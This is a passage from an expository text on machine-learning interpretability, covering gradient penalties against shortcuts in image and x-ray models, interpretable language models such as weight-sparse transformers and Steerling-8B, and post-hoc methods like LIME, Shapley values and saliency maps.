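| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
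|---|---|---|
| No patches | 98% | 96% |
| Patches, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |
| Patches, with a penalty on them | – | about 96% |

Without the penalty, the network still did far better than guessing, so it must also have learned something about the shapes of the digits. With the penalty, it did as well as if there had never been any patches. But this was an easy case, because the experimenters knew exactly where each patch was and the patches did not overlap with the digits.

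A similar test used a table of records made by joining four flower measurements to unrelated data on breast tumours. A network trained without a penalty averaged 92% accuracy on the test data, but 81% when the flower measurements were removed from that data. A network penalised during training for relying on those measurements was almost equally accurate with and without them.

In a simple model trained on tabular data, people can penalise the weights directly. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses five such penalties, two of which vary in strength with each feature's causal properties. Suppose a shadow on the lung and the hospital's code always agree in the training data, and any two weights that add up to 1 predict equally well. An equal penalty on the squared weights gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If the penalty on the hospital code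 is nine times as strong, the shadow's weight becomes 0.9 and the code's becomes 0.1. This only works if the shortcut has its own column and someone knows which column it is.

### From an explanation to a correction

Explaining a trained model can reveal a fault that guided training can then correct. Someone trains the network without restrictions, finds that its gradients are large on the grey patch, marks the patch and trains again. On the decoy digits, Ross and colleagues found that gradient maps revealed the patch, as did LIME, a post-hoc method that alters parts of an input and observes the effect.

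When nobody can say which inputs are irrelevant, a program can still train several models that use different evidence. It trains a first model and marks every input whose gradient is at least about two thirds of the largest one. It then trains a second model with a penalty for relying on the marked inputs, marks the inputs with the largest gradients in that model too, and repeats until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models.

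They tried this on 25-pixel images that a network could classify using either the corners or the top row. Ordinary training always found the corner rule. The second model in the loop used the top row, and the third did no better than guessing, since no other rule existed. On the decoy digits, the second model recovered full accuracy, but by the last round some models were using the patches again. An expert therefore still has to inspect the models, and cannot choose among them by their accuracy on data that contain the shortcut.

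### The penalty on real x-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested such penalties on two medical imaging tasks. The first was to recognise an enlarged heart in x-rays from two collections, one Spanish and one American. The Spanish collection supplied 90% of the patients with the condition in the training data but 10% in the test data. The second task was to recognise pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the x-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. They also built a version of each task in which the cue was unrelated to the disease in both training and testing.

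The mark was a circle that excluded the edges of the image for the hearts, and a set of boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia. The table gives average AUCs over ten training runs. GradMask is a variant of Ross and colleagues' penalty that uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores. The activation penalty compares the network's internal values for the full image with those for a copy in which the pixels outside the marked area are shuffled. The last row gives results for networks trained only on the shuffled copies, with no penalty.

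| Training | Heart, unrelated cue | Heart, reversed cue | Pneumonia, unrelated cue | Pneumonia, reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Activation penalty | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

When the cue was unrelated to the disease, no method raised the AUC by more than 0.01 over ordinary training, and the activation penalty lowered it a lot. When the cue was reversed, Ross and colleagues' penalty did not help on either task. GradMask helped on both, though on pneumonia it only brought the network from far below chance to about chance. On the heart task, hiding the edges during training worked at least as well as any penalty, although the results varied widely between runs.

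Even these results may be too favourable, because Viviano and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation data in which the cue was already reversed. A hospital would seldom have such data, and if it did, it could train on some of them.

Viviano and colleagues also measured how well the pixels that mattered most to each network overlapped with the marked area. For pneumonia with the reversed cue, the activation penalty raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but by one measure the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best overlap but predicted no better than chance. Explanations and predictions had improved together in a synthetic task with a cue in the corner, but they did not on the x-rays, and the researchers came to doubt that maps of important pixels can diagnose poor generalisation. They acknowledge that they only used small medical datasets with severe shifts.

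### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the cue

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a network can ignore small changes in a cue while responding strongly to large ones. Suppose that a patch has brightness $c = 0$ in every training image of a healthy patient and $c = 1$ in every image of a sick one. A network could compute the log-odds of disease as

$$s = -4 + 40\max(c - 0.4,\, 0) - 40\max(c - 0.6,\, 0)$$

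The predicted risk is about 2% for a dark patch ($s = -4$) and about 98% for a bright patch ($s = 4$). The prediction depends entirely on the patch, but the penalty is zero because the slope is zero at both $c = 0$ and $c = 1$.

Training may not find such a solution. It evidently did not on the decoy digits, because accuracy recovered on test images whose patches had random shades. This test accuracy is also a better check than a second gradient map, which may look clean only because training forced those gradients to be small.

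Another remedy is to penalise the effect of a large change to the input, such as switching a borrower's marital status in the first section's example. Ross and colleagues used gradients instead, partly because penalising large changes requires someone to decide what a realistic change looks like, which is easy for marital status and harder for part of an x-ray. Viviano and colleagues' activation penalty takes the large-change approach by replacing the unmarked pixels with shuffled ones, and it did best on pneumonia with the reversed cue.

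A network can also learn a shortcut from inside the permitted area. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each test whether a single cue, such as sharpness, can separate the positive and negative images in a dataset. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but neither was a shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. An image that is sharper overall is also sharper in the lungs, so a radiologist cannot isolate the cue by outlining a region, and the data has to be improved instead.

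### Matching where people look

People can show a network what they consider important instead of marking what is irrelevant. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from an online game in which players uncover the parts of a photograph that a network needs to recognise the object. The game had produced maps of important pixels for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

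They first compared these maps with the gradient maps of 84 networks, on a scale where 100% is the level of agreement between people. The best network reached 38%. Among the more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. A network with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet had 22% agreement, about the same agreement as a network with 63% accuracy.

They then trained four networks with an added loss that penalizes differences between the two kinds of map. Before comparing the maps, the program rescales both to the same average and spread, so nobody has to specify how large a gradient should be. It keeps only the areas of above-average importance and compares them at several levels of blur, so a small misalignment adds little to the loss.

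A vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. Two convolutional networks improved similarly. For a third, EfficientNetB0, agreement rose substantially but accuracy barely improved. The tests used ordinary photographs, so they do not show whether the networks would perform better under a distribution shift.

In a separate experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal. As more of the important pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did. Nobody had trained it to do this, which suggests that the added loss changed more than its gradient maps.

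### Matching what people find similar

Networks trained on photographs distinguish dog breeds well, but they can represent a lizard as more similar to a plant than to other animals because of its colour, texture or background. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues corrected this fault in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), using 4.7 million answers from people who saw three objects and chose the odd one out.

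A network answers the same question by computing a similarity $S$ for each pair of images $i$, $j$ and $k$. The probability that it pairs $i$ with $j$, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

If the similarity is 2 for a dog and a fish, 1 for a dog and a fern, and 0 for a fish and a fern, the network picks the fern as the odd one out with 67% probability.

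People had judged only 1,854 objects, too few to retrain a large network. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore adjusted a strong existing network, the teacher, to match its probabilities to people's answers, including how much people disagreed. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and variation between people limits the maximum to about 66.7%. The researchers then used the teacher to label ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to reproduce its probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

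The researchers tested the retrained networks by fitting a simple classifier to their internal representations. On ImageNet's ordinary test photographs with corrected labels, accuracy rose by 1.5% on average. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by 5.6 percentage points. It rose by 1.8% on blurred or noisy photographs and by 1.4% on drawings and sculptures, though some networks got slightly worse on these. Every network also improved on four tests in which the classifier learned a category such as "dog" from some breeds and was tested on others. When the classifier had only one example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases.

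These gains are more consistent than those on x-rays, perhaps because the correction reorganises the network's general knowledge of objects and does not require anyone to identify a particular shortcut.

### Whether the human input causes the gains

An extra penalty can improve a network even if it conveys no useful knowledge, because it reduces overfitting. Ross and colleagues point out that marking every input as irrelevant can improve generalisation on its own, as Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had shown in 1992. To test whether human knowledge caused a gain, experimenters can replace people's marks with random ones of the same size and check whether the gain remains.

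Researchers had trained networks that answer questions about pictures to attend to the areas that people consider important. This improved the networks' performance on test data whose distribution of answers differed from that of the training data. In 2020, Robik Shrestha, Kushal Kafle and Christopher Kanan used random areas as a control and found that they worked about as well. They concluded that the training had mainly stopped the networks from memorising which answers usually go with which questions.

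The location of the marks clearly mattered, however, in Ross and colleagues' 25-pixel images, although these were designed to have exactly two rules. Marking the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule, which a general preference for small gradients would not explain. When everything except the corners was marked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners reduced accuracy when data were scarce.

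Fel and colleagues' gains could have other causes too. They compared their retrained networks with published ones, and they report that their training recipe reproduced the published accuracy for two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. The same check matters more for the transformer, which benefited most. Pairing each photograph with another photograph's map during training would also show how much of the gain comes from people's tendency to mark the centre of a picture. The average of all the maps, which mostly reflects that tendency, agreed with people at least as well as half of the 84 networks did.

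As a closer control, Muttenthaler and colleagues had networks copy the teacher before it had been adjusted to people's answers. On a new set of judgements about very different objects, one transformer's agreement with people was 36% at first, 56% after copying the unadjusted teacher and 68% after copying the adjusted one. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from imitating a better network. For another network, copying the unadjusted teacher lowered agreement from 57% to 49%, while copying the adjusted one raised it to 69%. Human judgements clearly improved agreement with people, but the evidence that they improved accuracy is less direct. The teacher became more accurate on unfamiliar breeds and other subtypes after training on its own adjusted judgements, and imitation of a stronger network cannot explain that gain.

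### Valid evidence that people overlook

People do not always know which evidence is valid. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that this was possible, so they would not have known which areas to mark as relevant. Experts can also leave out evidence they use. A radiologist who outlines only the heart in an x-ray excludes the edges of the chest, even though doctors judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the chest's.

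Agreement between networks and people is falling, and Fel and colleagues think this may be because the best networks are now better than people at ImageNet. They think it equally likely that the networks exploit shortcuts in the dataset. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between cultures, so perfect agreement may not be desirable.

Ross and colleagues' penalty discourages a network from using a marked area, but the network can still use it if doing so improves its predictions enough. This is true whether the area contains valid evidence or a strong shortcut. If accuracy on ordinary test data falls after someone adds a penalty, the network may have stopped using either valid evidence or a shortcut. Telling which requires test data in which the suspected cue no longer accompanies the answer.

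## Language models built to be interpretable

Penalizing a model for using the wrong evidence only works if someone can mark that evidence, and nobody can do this for every word a language model writes. Some researchers have instead changed how they train language models so that people can follow more of the computation inside them.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer updates a list of numbers for each token, as a vision transformer does for each square of a photograph. Each position in the list is called a channel. Attention heads copy information between different tokens' lists, and neurons combine the channels within one list. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from every channel, and people can rarely say what it responds to.

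Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, name superposition as a suspected cause. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting them overlap. For example, two units can store three concepts as the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the two units together identify it. But the first unit alone is ambiguous, because it is active for all three concepts and has the value −0.5 for two of them. Connections between units are ambiguous too. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a single weight can belong to many circuits, which are sets of units and connections that together perform one task, and contribute differently to each.

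### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.

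An ordinary neuron in a model with 2,048 channels reads from all of them, but a sparse one may read from only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training tends to keep it in one place.

To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. A second program then searches for the smallest circuit that can do each task. It gives every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, a switch $m_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and replaces the node's value $x_i$ with

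$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training data. A node that is switched off therefore gives the same value whatever the input. The program looks for settings that keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

The sparse model's circuits had, on average, about one sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

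### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for matching quote marks with 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron is positive at any opening quote mark. Another is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.

At the end of the text, an attention head in a later layer scores the earlier tokens by the first neuron's value and copies the second neuron's value from the tokens that score highest. Suppose the opening quote scores 5 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. The quote's share of the head's attention is then

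$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 20} \approx 0.88$$

If the second neuron's value is −1 for a single quote, the head writes about −0.88, and the model closes the text with a single quote.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace a circuit that small without first knowing what task it performs.

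### The cost of sparsity

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss, but the wider model takes more computation even though most of the added weights are zero.

This waste comes largely from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, in training and in use. They expect better software to reduce this difference but not eliminate it.

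Gao and colleagues could not yet scale their sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 3,500 times as many as a sparse model with 50 million nonzero weights. The researchers hope to match GPT-3's capability, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse partner for a four-layer dense model, along with "bridges" that translate each model's internal values into the other's. When they changed the partner's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's values, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

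### Sorting texts by concepts

Concept bottlenecks leave the network's weights dense and make its last step readable. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) first applied them to classifying texts, such as positive and negative reviews. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A separate model then scored how similar each text was to each concept, so nobody had to label texts by hand.

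The researchers then corrected these scores using each text's correct class. If a concept belonged to a different class from the text, they set its score to zero. They trained a language model to reproduce the corrected scores and fitted a weighted sum to predict the class from them. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly when the language model was RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters.

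| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Concepts, uncorrected scores | Concepts, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction nearly closes the gap by putting the answer into the concept labels. If a negative review praises the food, its score for "amazing flavors" becomes zero, because that concept belongs to positive reviews. This trains the model to detect something like "a positive review that mentions flavour", so the labels themselves introduce leakage. The uncorrected scores avoid this problem, though mistakes by the scoring model may also have lowered their accuracy.

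The concepts kept some of their own meaning. In one review, a diner complained about the price but praised the lobster. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced" from the model, the concept "amazing flavors" helped turn the prediction positive, so the model must still have detected the praise. Removing "overpriced" changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about prices.

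### Writing text with a few concepts

Sun and colleagues also added concepts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which generates text. The concepts were just the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. A "sport" concept can help explain why an article is about football, but not why the next word is "goalkeeper". Nearly all the other information the model uses passes through a side channel of unlabelled values.

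To keep the topic out of the side channel, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the concept from the unlabelled values, and trained the channel to make those guesses no better than chance. They tested control by setting one concept to a high value and checking the topic of the resulting text. The extra training raised the success rate from 52% to 85% on news and from 21% to 76% on encyclopedia entries.

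They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a second language model finds the text more predictable.

| Dataset | Ordinary Llama 3 | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 41.5 | 37.6 |

Sun and colleagues consider these differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. But on Yelp reviews, the second model gave tokens about half the probability on average, which is a noticeable change even if the text remains grammatical.

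### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 labels

The company Guide Labs used far more concepts and included them from the start of training. It trained the 8-billion-parameter model introduced in *Steerling-8B* (2026) on 1.35 trillion tokens. This is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can predict several at once.

Guide Labs' technical report from June 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how the company labelled its training data. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts, including some separate labels for qualities such as tone. A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts to the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

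Steerling-8B splits the list of numbers $h$ that the transformer produces for each token into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of the labelled concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of a much larger set of unlabelled ones. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is what is left of $h$ after subtracting both sums. The score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the entries in $h$, so it splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

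However, the equation is exact because the remainder $\varepsilon$ is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so it would hold even if the labelled concepts were meaningless. Guide Labs randomly drops the remainder during training so that the model cannot depend on it. It also sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the recorded labels to limit leakage.

The unlabelled concepts are harder to rule out, because Guide Labs counts them as part of the readable structure. Its measure of "concept contribution" is

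$$\frac{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{unlabelled}|}{|\text{labelled}| + |\text{unlabelled}| + |\text{remainder}|}$$

where each term is a contribution to a token's score. If the labelled concepts contribute 1, the unlabelled ones 8 and the remainder 1, the measure is 90%, although the labels account for only a tenth of the score.

People can try to name the unlabelled concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands, including concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, and corrupted characters. But these names are post-hoc explanations, so they need the same checks as explanations of an ordinary model.

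### Evidence that people can understand these models better

The best evidence comes from a sparse model that predicts whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two. In Gao and colleagues' reading of its circuit, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If so, the model should wrongly close only one bracket when a nested list is long, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02.

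The researchers tested this on the full model, and it did fail on long nested lists. As they had predicted from the circuit, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused an error on a flat list. Long nested lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too. Predicting a new mistake is a much harder test of an explanation than plausibly describing familiar behaviour.

This success covers only part of what the model does. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts they left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers also acknowledge that replacing unused nodes with their average values is a weaker test than replacing them with varied values from other texts.

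*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* supports the approach with a different test, checking whether single weights have a meaning. It examines OpenAI's model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable on their own, far more than in the dense ones. Only nonzero weights matter here, since a weight of zero is trivial to explain.

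Guide Labs tested whether people understand Steerling-8B's labels. Annotators saw the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, other annotators then scored possible names from 1 to 5. The machine-written names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar but different concepts.

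This is good evidence that most of the names suit the training text. It does not show that the model uses a concept the way its name suggests, or that someone who reads the concepts can predict what the model will write. The labels are also noisy. On new passages, a language-model judge rated the assigned concepts' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means a concept is at least minimally present.

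Guide Labs also reports that its models become more interpretable with scale on four measures. Three of them measure what the training penalties already target, such as predicting the recorded labels, so improvement with more training is unsurprising. For the fourth, a language model judges whether the tokens that a concept makes more likely match the concept's name. This measure is more informative because training did not target it directly.

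A forum post about the model *Steerling-8B* argues that a model trained to match labels could look interpretable even if the named concepts do not affect its decisions. *Steerling-8B*'s concepts can affect its output because they are part of the sum that determines each token's score, but the size of the effect depends on how much of the score comes from the labelled part. As in other concept bottleneck models, the network that computes the concepts is a black box, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

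### Evidence about performance

None of these experiments shows that readability makes a language model substantially more capable. Sparse models are far less capable for the same amount of computation. Sun and colleagues' classifiers scored between 0.6 percentage points below and 0.3 above ordinary RoBERTa, and the gains depended on the corrected labels.

Guide Labs makes the weaker claim that interpretability lowers performance only a little. It reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't show how much the concepts lower performance, because the other models also differ in their data and training methods. Steerling-8B's smaller amount of training computation could explain the whole shortfall, or better data could hide a loss caused by the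 concepts.

Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training a series of smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The company reports that concepts shift the "compute-optimal scaling exponents" by a small, fixed amount, and concludes that the loss in performance does not grow with scale. But such exponents usually describe how best to divide a budget between more parameters and more data, so a shift in them does not directly measure this loss. If the exponent for the error shifted, the relative gap in error between the two kinds of model would grow with scale, as explained earlier, though perhaps slowly. A difference of 0.002 in that exponent would widen the gap by only about 1.4% for each thousandfold increase in computation.

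The smaller models also predicted Steerling-8B's loss only to within 0.11, or about 12% in perplexity, so the concepts could still worsen perplexity by a few percent at full size. Training a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concepts would measure that effect directly.

All these performance figures for Steerling-8B come from its developer, Guide Labs. The software the company released can run the model but does not include the training code. Outsiders can therefore test the finished model, but they would have to rebuild much of the training process to check how much the concepts reduce its performance.

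Steerling-8B is also small by current standards. Training a transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about $6.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations for Steerling-8B, a fifth of the figure for GPT-3. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 46 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. Sun and colleagues' largest model also has 8 billion parameters, but they added their concepts to a model Meta had already trained, so their results give little evidence of what a model would lose if concepts were present from the start.

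## Explaining a model after training

Guide Labs had to build concepts into Steerling-8B from the start of training. Most people who want a model explained did not train it, and they may not be able to retrain it or even see its parameters. They need methods that work on a finished model, by running it on altered inputs or by examining its internal numbers.

A very small model is enough to compare the main methods. Suppose a lender scores an applicant's risk as

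$$f(a, b) = 10a + 20b + 30ab$$

where $a$ is 1 if her debt is high, $b$ is 1 if she has late payments, and both are otherwise 0. The last term adds 30 points when the two problems occur together.

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0 | 20 |
| High debt | 10 | 60 |

An applicant with both problems scores 60 and asks why. The methods below need only the four scores in the table, not the formula.

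### Fitting a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME makes altered copies of an input by switching parts of it off, such as words in a text or patches of a photograph. It runs the black box on each copy, then fits a weighted sum $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

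Here $D(z)$ is the distance between a copy $z$ and the original, so copies that resemble the original get more weight. The user chooses $\sigma$, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The user also limits the number of features in $g$ to keep the explanation short.

The applicant with both problems has only four possible copies, including the unaltered one. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is $-7.5 + 25a + 35b$. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the best fit is $-13.3 + 30a + 40b$. As the weight of the more distant copies shrinks towards zero, the fit approaches $-30 + 40a + 50b$. The importance of high debt can therefore be anything from 25 to 40 points, depending on how the copies are weighted, which is independent of the lender's model.

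With more features, there are too many copies to try all of them, so LIME samples them at random. Two runs on the same prediction can therefore give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness on models whose workings they knew. They trained readable classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten features for any one review, and treated them as black boxes. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the features that the classifiers had used. They also describe cases in which LIME must fail. If a network classifies a photograph as "retro" because of its sepia tint, switching off patches will not reveal the reason, because the tint covers the whole image. If the black box's output varies very irregularly even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well,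 though the size of the fitting error gives the user some warning.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley attribution, which comes from game theory, removes the need to choose $\sigma$. It starts from a baseline, here an applicant with neither problem, and adds the features one at a time. If high debt arrives first, it adds 10 points and the late payments then add 50. If the late payments arrive first, they add 20 and high debt then adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives

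$$\phi_a = \frac{10 + 40}{2} = 25, \qquad \phi_b = \frac{50 + 20}{2} = 35$$

and the two attributions add up to the applicant's 60 points. With $M$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over every set of the other features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$.

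Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for Shapley values on the ground that they are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. A feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present. They also found the sample weights that make LIME's fit produce Shapley values. Calculating the values exactly for 20 features requires more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

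The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Few models can score an applicant whose income is missing, so the software has to fill in a value. Lundberg and Lee define the score with missing features as the average prediction over people who share the known features, but to simplify the calculation they often draw the missing values independently of the known ones. The two methods can credit different features. Suppose a model uses only income, and spending rises and falls exactly with income. Drawing the missing values independently gives spending no credit, which is faithful to the model's computation. Averaging over people who share the known features gives income and spending half the credit each, even though the model ignores spending, because knowing someone's spending reveals her income.

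Attributions also discard information that the applicant might need. A second lender might use the model $g(a, b) = 25a + 35b$, which also gives her 60 points, with the same attributions of 25 and 35. Someone who reads that late payments account for 35 of her 60 points may expect her score to drop to 25 once they no longer count against her. That is correct under $g$, but under $f$ an applicant with high debt and no late payments scores 10.

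### Saliency maps and the test with random weights

For photographs, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect a prediction. The gradient maps described earlier are the simplest kind. They look noisy, so researchers developed versions that average the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, or that change how the gradients pass back through the network to make the map sharper.

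In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a saliency map should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one layer after another from the output downwards, and compared the new maps with the old. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method based on the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, one of the sharper methods, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. People could easily have found these maps convincing because they highlighted the outlines of objects, which people would expect a network to use.

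The test can expose a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method is good, because a map that depended on the weights in a meaningless way would also pass. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can score well on such tests. They also found that channels with large values tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random, so a correct map need not change completely.

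### Rudin's argument about faithfulness

Rudin objects to all of these methods on more general grounds. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who doesn't know which cases are in the other 10% cannot rely on it in any particular case, and so, Rudin argues, cannot trust the model either. She prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

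Her second complaint is that a correct explanation can still leave out too much. She presents two maps for a photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it is a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same. The maps show where the network finds evidence but not how it uses that evidence. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct answer hide this weakness.

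The people who developed these methods accept the first step of her argument. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it completely describes the model. Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They disagree with her about what an incomplete explanation is useful for.

The reply to Rudin is that people usually have a specific question, and a partial account can answer it correctly. If the applicant asks whether she would score below 30 without the late payments, one run of the model gives 10, so the answer is yes. This is exactly right, although it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME's explanations marked the snow. That is a small part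 of what the classifier computes, but it answers the question of whether the classifier had learned to recognise wolves. (Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw the explanations and 25 did so afterwards.)

This reply works where someone can check the answer against the model, as in both of these examples. It does not justify giving an explanation that is right 90% of the time to a user who cannot check it.

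*No silver bullet* argues that readable models need explaining too. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether an applicant's debt is high. If it is, the tree refuses anyone with more than one late payment. Otherwise, it refuses anyone with more than three. An applicant with high debt and five late payments can read her path through the tree and conclude that her debt contributed to the refusal, but the tree would have refused her at any level of debt. She needs a further calculation to find that out, even though the whole model fits in two sentences.

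### When methods disagree

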